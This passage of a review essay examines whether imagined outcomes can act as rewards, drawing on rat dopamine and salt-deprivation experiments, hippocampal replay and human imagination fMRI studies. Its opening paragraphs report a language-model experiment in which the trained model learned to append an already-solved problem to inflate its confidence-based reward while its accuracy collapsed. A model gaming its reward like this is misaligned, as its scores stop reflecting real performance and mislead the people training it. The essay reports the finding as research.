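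Freezing the source of the reward does not solve the problem either. In one of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, a fixed copy of the original model scored the confidence of the model being trained. After about 100 updates, the trained model had learned to add a second problem, already solved, to the end of its answer. This raised its confidence score without helping it answer the original question, and its accuracy collapsed. The researchers saw no such exploitation when the scorer changed along with the model, though the later studies found that this arrangement also often fails with further training. A brain that paused learning in its reward predictors during imagination, as Byrnes proposes, might be vulnerable to similar exploitation.

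The added problem is also the closest any of these models came to having a rewarding thought. The model learned to write it because doing so triggered a reward. But the text was an easy piece of mathematics and didn't describe a good outcome for anyone.

### What would count as a rewarding thought

Neither line of research shows a language model being rewarded by picturing a good outcome. Llama's error-like feature responded to events in a game, and the neurons in the reasoning studies responded to real progress. The training rewards depended on how confident the model was in an answer or how consistent the answer was, regardless of what the answer described.

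An experiment could use the same left-or-right game. Between rounds, Llama would choose to write either a sentence imagining winning the highest reward or a neutral sentence of the same length. The prompt would state that neither choice affects the game. Researchers would check whether the error-like feature becomes more active when Llama imagines winning, and whether it also does so when similar words describe another player's win. They would also test whether Llama chooses to imagine winning more often, whether this preference lasts through hundreds of rounds without a reward, and whether it disappears when the feature is switched off. Because language models tend to repeat what is already in their text, the researchers would have to balance the two kinds of sentence at the start.

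That would test only signals during use. To test for a lasting effect, researchers could train a model with a reward function that takes input from a learned predictor of praise. Before each task, the model would write private notes on any subject. In one version, the predictor would learn only from real praise. In the other, it would also learn from the notes, treating each one as an occasion without praise. Byrnes's account predicts that after real praise stopped for good, the first model would keep writing about being praised and the second would gradually stop. Because the researchers would have built the route from thought to reward themselves, a positive result would show that such a mechanism can work in a learning system, but not that brains or existing language models have one.

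## Recordings and interventions in animals

Researchers can record single neurons in a rat, switch its dopamine neurons on for a moment and change its bodily needs overnight, although they can't choose its brain's learning rule the way engineers choose a Dreamer agent's. Researchers also control almost everything a laboratory rat eats, so they can check whether it values something that has never brought it a reward.

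### A sound that never came with milk

Sadacca, Jones and Schoenbaum (2016), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors*, ran such a test on 14 rats while recording from their midbrains. Over two days, the rats heard sound A followed by sound B 12 times and sound C followed by sound D 12 times, with no reward. For about six days after that, they received flavoured milk whenever B sounded and nothing when D sounded. On the test day, they heard A and C six times each without milk. They kept their heads in the food cup longer during A than during C.

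The rats had never received milk with A, and B was still worth nothing when they heard it after A. If they relied only on values stored from experience, A would have a value of 0 and its onset would produce a prediction error of 0. But if a rat can work forward from A to B to milk, A takes on value from B. With B worth 1 and a discount factor γ of 0.9, A is worth 0.9, and hearing it after a silence worth 0 produces an error of 0.9 × 0.9 − 0 = 0.81.

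The recordings fit the second calculation. Of the 102 neurons recorded on the test day, 52 had the firing pattern typical of dopamine neurons, and these fired more at the start of A than at the start of C. The neurons that best distinguished A from C also tended to best distinguish B from D, with a correlation of 0.63, so the same cells seem to receive both inferred and directly learned predictions.

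The rats might instead have linked A to milk in memory. If B reminded them of A while they were drinking, A could have gained value without inference on the test day. Sadacca and colleagues designed the experiment to make this unlikely. A always came before B, which makes B a poor reminder of A, and the rats heard B alone three times as often as the pair. In an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, switching off the orbitofrontal cortex, a frontal region important for inference, abolished the response to A but left the response to B intact.

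This result favours borrowed value, provided that the brain can calculate values when needed as well as look up stored ones. The burst at A still depends on milk that the rats drank while hearing B. It also reflects a belief, because the rats had reason to expect more milk. Six presentations are too few to show how long the burst would have lasted without more milk.

It isn't clear that this burst could reinforce anything. As described earlier, the rats in *Preconditioned cues have no value* would not press a lever to hear a sound in A's position. Schoenbaum's group ran that experiment partly to check whether memory links had given such sounds a value of their own, and the result suggests they had not. If a dopamine burst at A strengthened whatever came before it, the rats should have pressed. But neither experiment recorded dopamine while rats could press a lever for A, so the burst may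 have been absent or too weak during that test.

### Dopamine bursts that add no value

Other experiments suggest that a dopamine burst can teach an animal what follows a cue without making the cue valuable. In *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, researchers activated dopamine neurons while rats learned about a cue. Afterwards, the rats went to the food cup more often in response to the cue, but they would not work to obtain the cue.

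Because the researchers had activated the neurons only a few times, they devised a stricter test. Rats that hear sound A followed by sound B 12 times respond well to A once B predicts food, but rats that hear the pair 48 times respond less. If dopamine adds value to A, many extra bursts of dopamine should increase the response to A. If dopamine instead speeds up learning of the link between the sounds, extra bursts should act like extra pairings and reduce the response. The results supported faster learning of the link.

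Dopamine also responds to events unrelated to reward. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens of 14 rats while they learned about four neutral cues. Dopamine peaked at the start of every cue, and the peaks shrank over 12 trials. The researchers argue that the full pattern reflects how predictable each cue was, although novelty alone could explain the decline.

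These findings make dopamine even weaker evidence that thoughts can be rewarding, because a dopamine burst during a thought could just mean that the animal didn't expect what came to mind. To show that the thought is rewarding, researchers would need to find that the animal does more of whatever leads to it.

### A disgusting taste becomes attractive

Robinson and Berridge (2013), *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, used a cue for something that had always been bad, unlike the milk given to the rats that heard A. Kent Berridge also co-wrote the addiction review discussed earlier, but Mike Robinson is a different Robinson from that review's. The researchers trained 12 rats with a metal lever that slid out of the wall while a sound played, after which a device squirted a solution as salty as the Dead Sea into the rat's mouth. A second lever preceded sugar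 solution, and a third preceded nothing. The rats soon turned away whenever the salt lever appeared, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

After at least 50 pairings, the experimenters injected two drugs that imitate severe salt deficiency, a state the rats had never been in. The next day, the salt lever appeared without the salt solution. The rats approached, sniffed and nibbled the lever the first time it appeared. They engaged with it more than ten times as much as during training, although none had yet tasted the solution in the new state. One rat went to the spot before the lever came out. The rats showed no extra interest in the sugar lever and continued to ignore the third lever.

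The rats' interest in the salt lever continued over ten presentations without salt, and sometimes grew. When they finally received the concentrated salt solution, they made the tongue movements rats make when they like a taste. After their salt balance recovered, they lost most of their interest in the lever without tasting the solution again.

Stored value can't explain the rats' first approach to the lever, because every earlier experience had taught them that it led to something disgusting. Under the standard formula, the lever should have stayed repulsive until the rats tasted the salt and found that they now liked it.

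### Byrnes's reading of the salt experiment

In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024), Byrnes attributes the result to a predicted taste reaching the innate reward circuitry. He proposes that a short-term predictor learned to forecast salt when the lever appeared. The forecast is the same whether or not the rat needs salt, but when the body lacks salt, the innate circuit responds with a positive signal and overrides the learned estimate that the lever is bad. Evolution could have built in this rule because salt deficiency can kill an animal before it learns what to eat.

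On this account, the experiment supports answer (c), because an expectation triggers a reward signal that no past reward explains. The results also suggest that the expectation fades slowly when no salt arrives. If the predictor learned from the missing salt at a rate of 0.2, its forecast would have fallen to about a tenth of its starting strength over the ten presentations, but the rats' interest did not decline. Ten trials are still far fewer than the thousands that a lifelong daydream would involve.

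Byrnes isn't certain of his reading and considers another explanation less likely but worth testing. The rats had probably been slightly short of salt at times, and their ordinary food probably tasted slightly salty. They might therefore have learned from those meals, which the experimenters didn't count as training, that salt is good when the body needs it, and then generalised from mild saltiness to the Dead Sea solution.

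Related experiments show why such meals matter. Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine found that thirst makes rats seek sugar water only if they have previously drunk it while thirsty. Another group failed to reproduce the finding with more dilute sugar water. Dickinson and Balleine suggested that this was probably because the dilute solution tasted like plain water, which the rats had often drunk when thirsty.

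### Wanting recalculated

Robinson and Berridge interpret their result as a change in wanting. They use a formula from Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, which combines what the animal has learned with its present state. Leaving out later rewards, it is

wanting = learned value + log κ

where κ is 1 in the state in which the animal learned about the cue and rises when the body's need increases. If the lever's learned value is −2 and κ is 1, wanting is −2. If κ rises to 20, log κ is about 3 (using natural logarithms) and wanting becomes +1. Multiplying by κ would not work, because −2 × 20 gives −40 and the lever would become even more repulsive.

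If κ were a general boost, it would also have made the third lever attractive. The brain must therefore apply the change only to cues for salt, so the lever has to bring to mind what is coming as well as how good or bad it was. Dayan and Berridge (2014) argue in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* that the rats used a model of the world in which the lever leads to saltiness, then worked out afresh what saltiness was worth.

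In Pavlov's idea of stimulus substitution, a cue activates some of the brain areas that respond to the outcome itself, which would be a rudimentary form of imagining the outcome. Dayan and Berridge stress that the animal doesn't mistake the cue for the outcome. For example, when the arrival of another rat signals food, a hungry rat grooms its companion and doesn't try to eat it.

The rats had no memory of saltiness being pleasant, so a learned model couldn't supply the new value. Something innate had to connect the expected taste with the body's need. Dayan and Berridge call this process model-based, while Byrnes objects that the term lumps together a learned model of the world and an inherited rule. Despite their disagreement over the term, both accounts require an innate response to a taste that the animal expects but hasn't yet received.

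Byrnes's circuit produces a signal the rat could learn from, whereas wanting could draw the rat to the lever without causing any lasting learning. An experiment could distinguish the two accounts by letting salt-deprived rats press a new button that makes the salt lever appear but never delivers salt. If the lever's appearance triggers a reward signal, the rats should learn to press the button.

### Was there a dopamine signal?

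The taste of salt can switch from punishment to reward. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* found that dopamine neurons in well-nourished rats fired below their resting rate when the rats tasted a salty solution. After salt depletion, the same taste produced larger peaks than the researchers had previously seen for sugar. A reward function that takes account of the body's needs should behave this way, but the rats were responding to salt they were actually tasting.

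The evidence about expected salt is mixed. Robinson and Berridge examined the brains of another 21 rats for Fos, a protein that neurons make after strong activity. When the lever appeared during salt deficiency, Fos rose more than 450 percent above normal in the ventral tegmental area, a midbrain region that contains dopamine neurons. Salt deficiency without the lever produced no significant rise there. But Fos takes an hour or more to build up, so it can't show whether the neurons fired when the lever appeared or later, while the rats gnawed it.

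Gnawing can't explain all the results. Dayan and Berridge describe an earlier experiment in which the salt cue was only a sound, so the rats had nothing to approach or gnaw. Neurons in the ventral pallidum, a region that receives signals from the nucleus accumbens, still fired most when the cue and salt deficiency occurred together.

Sadacca and colleagues cite contrary evidence from a 2016 study by Cone and colleagues, in which salt depletion did not immediately change the dopamine that a cue released in the nucleus accumbens. That release should have changed immediately if the innate circuit sends its new reward signal through that dopamine. The signal may take another route, or rats may approach the lever through a mechanism that involves no reward signal. Byrnes's reading explains the behaviour well, but these recordings don't yet confirm it.

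### Expectations that reach only a few seconds ahead

Dickinson and Balleine's experiment with thirst also suggests a limit on how far ahead such expectations work. While hungry, their rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. The experimenters then made the rats thirsty and disconnected the lever and chain so that neither delivered anything. Only rats that had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty pressed the lever more than they pulled the chain.

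Byrnes thinks timing may explain the difference from the salt experiment. The salt arrived the instant the metal lever withdrew, but a rat that wanted sugar water had to press, walk to a tray and open a flap. He proposes that forecasts of bodily reactions fade within seconds of delay or distraction, while learned value attaches to much earlier actions. In one of Balleine's studies, rats that had learned to work for food while hungry still pressed eagerly when full but rarely opened the flap to get the food, so their hunger affected only the action closest to eating.

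Dickinson noticed something similar in himself. On holiday in Sicily, he ate watermelon in the afternoon and was sick that evening after too much wine. The next day he was thirsty and went looking for watermelon, and the thought of it did not make him feel ill. He felt nausea only when he was close enough to see the fruit, and he gagged when he tasted it.

This limit creates a problem for answer (c). If forecasts of bodily reactions work only when the outcome is seconds away, most daydreams should never activate the reward circuitry. In a January 2026 update to his essay, Byrnes accepted that some human predictors must work further ahead. He points out that after gagging, Dickinson would probably have felt his stomach churn at just the idea of watermelon. That is plausible, but the rat experiments don't demonstrate it.

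A signal triggered by an expectation might also reinforce an unrelated action. In a 1983 experiment that Byrnes discusses, some rats had a lever that opened a door to salt water, while a door to plain water opened by itself. For other rats, the lever opened the plain-water door and the salt-water door opened by itself. Once deprived of salt, both groups pressed equally often, and rats that had tasted more salt in training pressed more. Byrnes suggests that just being in the cage made the rats expect salt, and that the resulting positive signal encouraged whatever they thought of doing next. By the same logic, a pleasant thought could reinforce whatever action happened to accompany it.

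### Learning about food that isn't there

In 1981 the psychologist Peter Holland tested whether rats can learn about a food they are only imagining. *Variables influencing conditioning-evoked hallucinations* describes the method. Rats first learned that a tone came with sugar solution. Holland then gave them no sugar and paired the tone with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. The rats later consumed less sugar, although sugar and illness had never occurred together. Holland concluded that the tone had brought the sugar to mind and that the rats had linked this mental image to feeling ill.

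The food might instead have reminded the rats of the tone, which then reminded them of the illness. Holland checked this with rats that had received the food before the tone, an order that should make the food a better reminder of the tone. These rats showed no aversion to the food.

The result partly supports answer (b), since the rats learned about an absent food much as if they had just eaten it. But they learned from a real illness, so the result doesn't show that a thought can produce its own teaching signal. The tone had also given the rats a reason to expect sugar, so this was more belief than idle imagining.

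Holland's finding counts against the idea that learning pauses during imagination. Byrnes argued that someone daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider appears should not learn to fear the singer. Holland's rats had sugar in mind when they became ill, and they learned to avoid sugar. Nausea may be a special case, because it usually starts long after the meal that caused it, and an animal that could learn only about what was in front of it would never identify the bad food. The brain could therefore pause learning in a fear predictor but not for nausea, though an account that relies on a general pause has to explain the exception.

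Healthy brains may be able to distinguish remembered food from food they are tasting. *Impaired Reality Testing in Mice Lacking Phospholipase Cβ1* adapted Holland's method for 76 mice, half of which lacked an enzyme that helps relay signals inside cells. The mice learned over three or four days that a smell predicted food, and some then received lithium chloride just before smelling it again. The aversion persisted in the mice without the enzyme, which the researchers interpret as failing to distinguish a mental image from reality. If so, this ability depends on particular brain chemistry, and a mechanism that pauses learning could rely on it.

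### Replay and reward

Rats' brains also produce activity like that seen during an experience when no cue prompts it. The hippocampus, a region essential for memory and navigation, contains place cells, which each fire when the animal is in a particular spot. When a rat pauses or sleeps, these cells sometimes fire in the order of a route it has run, compressed into a fraction of a second. Much of this replay occurs during brief bursts of activity called sharp-wave ripples.

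Replay could spread value along a route, as Dyna's imagined steps do. Suppose three squares lead to food worth 1, all start with a value of 0, and the learning rate is 1. If the brain replays the squares once in the order the rat ran them, only the last gains value. If it replays them once backwards, the last square gets 1, the middle one 0.9 and the first 0.81. *Spatial localization of hippocampal replay requires dopamine signaling* (2025) cites evidence that backward replay becomes more frequent at highly rewarding places while forward replay does not. It also cites experiments in which interrupting ripples impaired spatial learning and lengthening them improved it.

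Reward-related signals can also appear when an animal is choosing. Neuroscientists recorded from the ventral striatum of rats in a maze with several T-shaped junctions, where place cells were already known to represent the routes ahead. Cells that respond to reward also fired at choice points, before the rat reached any food. This firing could help the rat compare its options, but it could reflect learned value just as easily as a reward signal.

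In *VTA neurons coordinate with the hippocampal reactivation of spatial experience*, Gomperts, Kloosterman and Wilson (2015) recorded simultaneously from the hippocampus and the ventral tegmental area of five rats. Three rats had to remember which way they had last turned, and two ran along a straight track for food. Of 84 midbrain neurons, 47 responded to reward. Around hippocampal ripples, 13 of the 84 fired more and seven fired less, and 17 of these 20 also responded to reward.

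About a quarter of the ripples contained a recognisable replay of a route. The reward-responsive neurons changed their firing almost twice as much during these ripples as during the others. The effect was just as strong six seconds or more after the rat had reached the food, so eating doesn't explain it.

The neurons were also slightly more likely to fire when the replay reached a place where the rat had found food, as they would need to if the rat were learning from remembered rewards. Reward sites made up about 47 percent of the locations replayed when a reward-responsive neuron fired, compared with about 45 percent of all replayed locations, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. Most of these neurons had electrical signals typical of dopamine cells, though the recordings couldn't prove that they were.

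This is the best animal evidence for answer (b), because the replay of a route in memory coincides with activity in neurons that normally respond to reward. It doesn't distinguish a replayed reward from a rise in expected value, since both would occur as the replay approached the food. The timing also doesn't show that the rats valued any place more afterwards.

Causation could also run in either direction between replay and the activity of reward-responsive neurons. Activity in the midbrain followed the start of ripples by about 84 milliseconds, which suggests that the hippocampus influences these neurons. But Gomperts and colleagues cite an experiment in which activating dopamine cells during learning increased replay in later sleep, and the 2025 work on dopamine and replay found that dopamine is necessary for replay to concentrate on particular places. *Post-learning replay of hippocampal-striatal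 activity is biased by reward-prediction signals* (2025) reports that reward predictions influence what the brain replays after learning. Past rewards may therefore determine which memories the brain replays, without the replay producing new reward signals.

Lansink, Goltstein and colleagues (2009) found in *Hippocampus leads ventral striatum in replay of place-reward information* that place cells usually fired before reward-related cells in the ventral striatum during replay in sleep. The sleeping brain can therefore reactivate a place together with the reward found there. But Gomperts and colleagues found that midbrain reward neurons were less closely tied to ripples in deep sleep, and less active during periods of replay. The brain may be able to replay the memory of a reward without the teaching signal that accompanied it, which would keep sleeping animals from learning too much from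 their own memories.

### When experimenters add the reward

In an experiment published in 2015, Gaetan de Lavilléon and colleagues supplied the teaching signal artificially. When a place cell fired in a sleeping mouse, they immediately stimulated the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of nerve fibres whose stimulation is rewarding. After waking, the mice headed for the spot that the cell represented, which Gomperts and colleagues describe as goal-directed behaviour.

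The mice had received nothing at that spot while awake that could explain their new preference. Brain activity representing a place can therefore gain value when a reward signal accompanies it, even during sleep. This is a problem for the strongest version of Byrnes's pause, in which nothing imagined can change what the brain has learned. However, his proposal is mainly about predictors of bodily reactions, and this experiment may have changed a different kind of value.

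But the experimenters provided the reward, so the result can't show that replay triggers one naturally. It does show that the brain could learn from a reward signal if thinking of a place set one off, which is half of what answer (c) needs. To test whether replay does set one off, researchers could detect replay of one place and silence the midbrain reward neurons only at those moments. If the animal then valued that place less than places replayed without silencing, the neurons' activity during replay must normally help to maintain or increase value.

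### Inferring what an animal expects

Methods like these can time a signal to within milliseconds and show what happens without it, but it is harder to establish what the animal is thinking. Gomperts and colleagues could work out a running rat's position to within about eight centimetres from its hippocampal activity, and they used the same method to identify the places in a replay. But a replayed route to food could be a memory, a plan or a fantasy, and the animal can't report which.

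*Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* points out that researchers who know the reward and measure the prediction error from dopamine activity can calculate what the animal predicted. If a drop of juice worth 1 produces a dopamine response of 0.3, the monkey had predicted 0.7.

The idea came from a task in which a juice reward always arrived, but after a random number of steps. A monkey that only counted missed rewards would expect juice less with each step, while one that understood the task would expect it more, because the reward became more likely the longer it waited. The dopamine response can show which kind of prediction the brain is using if the response is a prediction error about reward, but it can't show whether the monkey was picturing the juice or only had a sense that something good was due.

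## Brain scans of people imagining good outcomes

Unlike a rat, a person can picture a scene on request and then rate how pleasant it felt. But functional MRI, the usual way of measuring human brain activity, is much less precise than recording single neurons. It tracks changes in blood oxygen, which lag the activity of large groups of neurons by several seconds, and it can't show whether any of those neurons released dopamine.

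Dabas, Bruckner and colleagues (2025, *Learning from imagined experiences via an endogenous prediction error*) used functional MRI to test whether people learn from events they only imagine. Each participant listed 90 people they knew and rated the last 30 for liking and familiarity. The researchers wanted acquaintances the participant had no strong feelings about, and they used the last 30 because people tend to list their favourites first. They assigned the six most neutral in pairs to a high-reward group, a low-reward group and a baseline group that didn't appear in the task.

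On each trial in the scanner, participants saw one name from the high-reward group and one from the low-reward group, and tried to pick the person more likely to bring a pleasant scene. A sentence then described a scene with the chosen person, which participants imagined for eight seconds and rated for pleasantness. For example, Sally might wish you a happy birthday or return your bike broken. Scenes were pleasant 80 percent of the time for high-reward people and 30 percent of the time for low-reward people, and the rest ranged from neutral to unpleasant. Participants earned €10 an hour whatever they chose and weren't expecting any other real reward.

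Fifty people took part, and the researchers excluded one who fell asleep. Over 96 trials, each of the remaining 49 chose the high-reward people more than half the time. Afterwards, their liking for the high-reward people had increased relative to the baseline group, while their liking for the low-reward people had not measurably changed. Participants who chose the high-reward people more often also tended to show a larger gain in liking for them relative to the low-reward people, with a correlation of 0.40.

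### Fitting a learning rule to the choices

The researchers then asked whether the Rescorla-Wagner rule could explain the sequence of choices. They converted each pleasantness rating to 1 or 0 and used it as the reward. Every acquaintance started with a value of 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.2, for example, a pleasant scene with Sally would raise her value to 0.6, and an unpleasant scene next would lower it to 0.48. Over many trials, values would fluctuate around 0.8 for high-reward people and 0.3 for low-reward people, provided participants rated the scenes as intended.

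The table compares this model with four others. The score measures how badly a model predicts a participant's choices, with a penalty for each number that the researchers can adjust to improve the fit.

| Model | What drives the choice | Average score (lower is better) | Participants it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescorla-Wagner | Learned value of each person | 62.2 | 32 |
| Combined | Learned value and habit | 64.5 | 6 |
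| Habit | Repeating earlier choices | 73.0 | 11 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Keeping a person after a pleasant scene, switching after an unpleasant one | 111.5 | 0 |
| No learning | Random choice | 135.0 | 0 |

Rescorla and Wagner's rule was the best single model for the group as a whole, but its lead over the combined model was small. The combined model predicted the choices slightly better and ranked lower only because the comparison penalizes its two extra adjustable parameters. For 11 of the 49 participants, the best model used no rewards.

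Activity in the ventral striatum during the eight seconds of imagining rose and fell with the prediction error the model calculated for each trial. The researchers had also expected a link with the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, a region near the front of the brain that is active when people think about others. Its activity patterns differed between acquaintances, and its overall activity at the moment of choice followed the current value of the chosen person. Its activity was also more closely coupled with that of the ventral striatum when the prediction error was larger. Dabas and colleagues suggest that the striatum updates the values represented in the prefrontal region. That would fit the model, but coupling doesn't show which region influences the other, or whether a third region drives both.

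Roland Benoit, the study's senior author, says in the Max Planck Society's news release *Positive Thoughts Shape Our Relationships* that learning from imagination works "very much the same way in the brain" as learning from real events. The release also describes a small burst of dopamine as part of the process. This is a reasonable guess, but the scans couldn't check it.

The link with prediction errors is also not very specific. The error is the rating minus the expected value, so activity that followed only the ratings would correlate with it too. A true prediction error should also depend on expectation, so a birthday greeting from someone who usually brings pleasant scenes should produce a smaller response than the same greeting from someone who rarely does.

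### Could people have learned without imagining?

A participant could have done well at the choice task without picturing anything, just by noticing that Sally's name usually appeared with nice sentences and choosing her. The model can't rule this out. If participants rated the nice sentences as pleasant and the others as unpleasant, the model would receive the same ones and zeros whether participants were counting sentences or learning from imagined pleasure.

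Dabas and colleagues offer several pieces of evidence that imagining mattered. They estimated how vividly participants imagined each scene, using a pattern of whole-brain activity that earlier research had linked to vivid thoughts about the future. The estimates suggested vivid imagining in both groups, and more with high-reward people. Among scenes with high-reward people, the more vivid ones received more extreme ratings. A response lasting the full eight seconds also fitted activity in the ventral striatum better than a brief response to the sentence appearing.

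The participants were therefore probably imagining as instructed, but this doesn't show that the imagining caused the learning. Pleasant sentences may be easier both to picture and to associate with a name. To test this, a second group could read the same sentences while doing a task that makes them hard to picture, such as checking for spelling mistakes. If their preferences changed just as much, imagining would be unnecessary for the learning.

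The liking ratings are better evidence, because a person doesn't become more likeable just by being a cue for pleasant sentences in an experiment. In most scenes the acquaintance also didn't cause the event, so participants weren't simply drawing conclusions about anyone's character. One pleasant scene, for instance, was having an ice cream together on a hot day.

But the participants' own choices make the ratings harder to interpret. Someone who chose high-reward people on 75 percent of trials would have imagined them 72 times and low-reward people only 24 times. According to Dabas and colleagues, their group's earlier research showed that repeatedly imagining something tends to make people like it more, whatever happens in the scene. Repetition alone could therefore explain why ratings rose more for high-reward people, and why the gain was largest in participants who chose them most often.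 The baseline group doesn't rule this out, because participants never imagined those people during the task. To separate the effects of reward and repetition, the computer could choose the person on each trial and show everyone equally often.

### Why liking did not fall

If people learn from imagined events as they do from real ones, imagining broken bikes and other disappointments should make them like someone less. This didn't happen with the low-reward group. Dabas and colleagues give three possible reasons: participants imagined these scenes less vividly, many of the scenes were neutral rather than unpleasant, and the general benefit of being imagined may have cancelled out any loss.

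All three are plausible, but the result also fits a learner that registers rises in value and ignores falls. Such a learner would never unlearn a pleasant daydream, as the cake loop showed. The Rescorla-Wagner model best described most participants' choices, and it lowers a person's value after each unpleasant scene, which suggests that participants did learn from those scenes to some extent. Having participants imagine someone doing real harm, as often and as vividly as they imagine the pleasant scenes, would show whether liking can fall too.

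### Is the pleasure a reward signal?

Dabas and colleagues conclude that there is "no need for an actual reward to trigger learning". Their results support this if "reward" means juice or money. But the results don't show whether the scenes triggered reward signals, because the Rescorla-Wagner rule has no separate term for future value, so anything that raises a person's value has to enter the formula as a reward.

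The temporal-difference formula allows another interpretation. Real birthday greetings have come with cake and company, so an imagined one may already have value. Moving from the thought of Sally to the greeting would then produce a positive error without any reward signal, as in the compliment example, and Sally would gain value as Pavlov's black square did. Her value would rise in much the same way if the imagined greeting triggered its own reward signal.

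The experiment therefore supports answer (b), that people update their values from imagined events much as they do from real ones. It does not show whether the pleasure of imagined events comes from past rewards or from a reward signal that the thought triggers.

### Value that passes from a friend to a place

An earlier experiment from Benoit's group made it easier to identify where the value came from. In *Forming attitudes via neural activity supporting affective episodic simulations*, Benoit, Paulus and Schacter (2019) asked participants to name 100 places and 150 people they knew. For each participant, the researchers chose 28 places the participant felt neutral about. They paired half of these places with the people the participant liked most and half with people the participant disliked. For each pair, the participant imagined meeting that person at that place, three times in all.

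Participants liked both kinds of place more afterwards, but the gain was larger for places where they had imagined meeting someone they liked. This result came from only 18 of the 30 people scanned, because the researchers had to drop the other 12, mostly for moving their heads. After registering their plan in advance, they repeated the experiment outside the scanner with 30 new participants and found the same pattern. This time they also matched the liked and disliked people for familiarity, which they had not fully managed in the first experiment.

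This design avoids two of the problems with the later study. Participants imagined every pair equally often, so the number of repetitions can't explain the difference. The experimenters supplied only a name and a place, and participants made up the meeting themselves. Still, participants saw the two names together on the screen, and people can come to like a neutral thing more just from seeing it next to something they like.

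During the imagined meetings, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain, reflected how much the participant liked the person and predicted how much more they would like the place afterwards. Benoit and colleagues interpret this as a transfer of emotional value from the person to the place. This is a particularly clear case of borrowed value, because the participant came to value the person through real events, and imagining passed some of that value to a place where the two had perhaps never met.

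Places paired with disliked people also gained value, and the low-reward acquaintances in the later study did not lose value. Benoit and colleagues had no neutral people for comparison, so they couldn't tell whether pairing places with disliked people had limited a general rise in liking. Neither experiment showed that imagining can make people like something less.

### Preferring a path because one has imagined it

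Imagining can also lead people to choose badly. In the experiments in *Imaginative Reinforcement Learning* (2017), by Gershman and colleagues, participants made sequences of decisions and sometimes imagined a path before choosing. They tended to follow the paths they had imagined, even when another path was better. This bias was related to how optimistic they were about the rewards along the imagined path.

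A model could reproduce the effect by adding a bonus to imagined rewards. If one path is worth 0.5 and another 0.6, a bonus of 0.2 for imagining the first raises its value to 0.7, and the learner takes it. No earlier reward justifies the bonus, so it could indicate the extra reward signal that answer (c) requires. It could equally be a forecasting error, like the starting values that led Dyna agents towards a border they could never enter.

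Feedback about the real rewards greatly weakened the bias, which fits a forecasting error better than a reward signal triggered by thinking about a path. People who learn that a path leads to poor rewards should stop overrating it, but learning this would not necessarily stop such a signal. However, the feedback may not have removed the bias entirely, and people who weigh both imagined and real rewards might also give less weight to the imagined ones once real ones were available. In the scans, activity in a network of brain regions involved in valuation predicted the bias, as expected under either explanation.

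### Paying to remember

In these experiments, imagining changed the value of an acquaintance, a place or a path. *Savoring the past* (Speer, Bhanji and Delgado, 2014) tested whether people value the thought itself. Participants recalled events from their lives in response to cues such as a family holiday or packing for a trip. They were willing to give up money to recall happy memories.

*Remembrance of happy things past*, a commentary describing the scans, reports that happy memories produced more activity than neutral ones in the caudate, a part of the striatum, and in several frontal regions. The more positive a participant's feelings, the more active the caudate and the medial prefrontal cortex were. Participants whose mood improved after the task showed more activity in the ventral striatum and the putamen, another part of the striatum. The commentary also argues that happy memories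 lose this rewarding quality in depression.

Speer and colleagues conclude that recalling happy memories is intrinsically valuable. Their participants did treat recall as worth having for its own sake, giving up money for it with no prize in return. Of these experiments, theirs comes closest to showing that people seek out pleasant thoughts. But a learner whose thoughts had only borrowed value would also pay for them until that value faded. The memory of a family holiday, for example, may simply retain some of the value of the real food, rest and company. If recall also improved people's mood for longer than the memory lasted, that would be another reason to pay for it.

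Remembering also differs from imagining in that people believe their holiday happened. This belief isn't news, so it shouldn't produce a prediction error the way working out a compliment does. But remembering being loved or successful may reassure someone about the future. Comparing remembered holidays with equally vivid and pleasant invented ones would show how much people pay for the truth of a memory and how much for the experience of thinking about it.

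### Imagined money and the midbrain

Most dopamine neurons have their cell bodies in the midbrain, so activity there is a somewhat more direct sign of dopamine signaling than activity in the striatum. In *Predicting the imagined contents using brain activation* (2021), Miyapuram, Schultz and Tobler scanned 12 people as they looked at abstract patterns. One pattern preceded a picture of a £20 note and another preceded a scrambled picture. Two more patterns were cues to imagine the note or the scrambled picture while the screen stayed blank.

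The midbrain responded to money whether participants saw it or imagined it. The researchers then trained a simple classification program on midbrain responses to real pictures and tested it on responses to imagined ones. The program distinguished imagined money from imagined scrambled pictures with 75 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This was about 18 correct out of 24, since each of the 12 participants imagined both kinds of picture.

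The responses to seen and imagined money must therefore have something in common, but it need not be reward. The program may have picked up a difference in interest or attention, because a banknote is more familiar and meaningful than a scrambled picture. Money also has borrowed value, which the thought of a £20 note could bring back without triggering a reward signal. A better comparison would be a picture of a familiar object that people neither want nor avoid.

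Bulganin and Wittmann (2015), in *Reward and Novelty Enhance Imagination of Future Events in a Motivational-Episodic Network*, showed directly that old rewards can affect such responses. On the first day, participants saw one set of words that always led to money and another that never did. The next day, they imagined events in their own future using these words and some new ones. Words that had led to money made the imagined scenes more vivid and were accompanied by more activity in the striatum and in the part of the midbrain that contains dopamine neurons. The extra activity could have come from the money received the day before rather than from imagining a pleasant future, since the words had no other connection with reward. New words also raised activity in these regions, although they had never led to money. The dopamine bursts that rats show for neutral cues raised the same difficulty.

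Other experiments find overlap elsewhere in the brain. *Human Medial Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Recruited During Experience of Imagined and Real Rewards* (2010) reports that this region, just above the eyes, was active for both tangible and imagined rewards, and more active when people imagined something rewarding than when they imagined something else. But different neurons within the region may respond to real and imagined rewards. Even if the same neurons respond to both, they could represent how good something would be without sending a learning signal.

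In *Medial Prefrontal Cortex*, participants imagined objects while imagining themselves in a state of need. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex varied with how much the imagined need changed an object's value to them. The caudate responded more to objects that suited the need. These people could revalue an object for a need they didn't have, whereas the rats in the Dead Sea salt experiment wanted the lever only when their bodies lacked salt. As with imagined anger, though, the value may have belonged only to the imagined scene.

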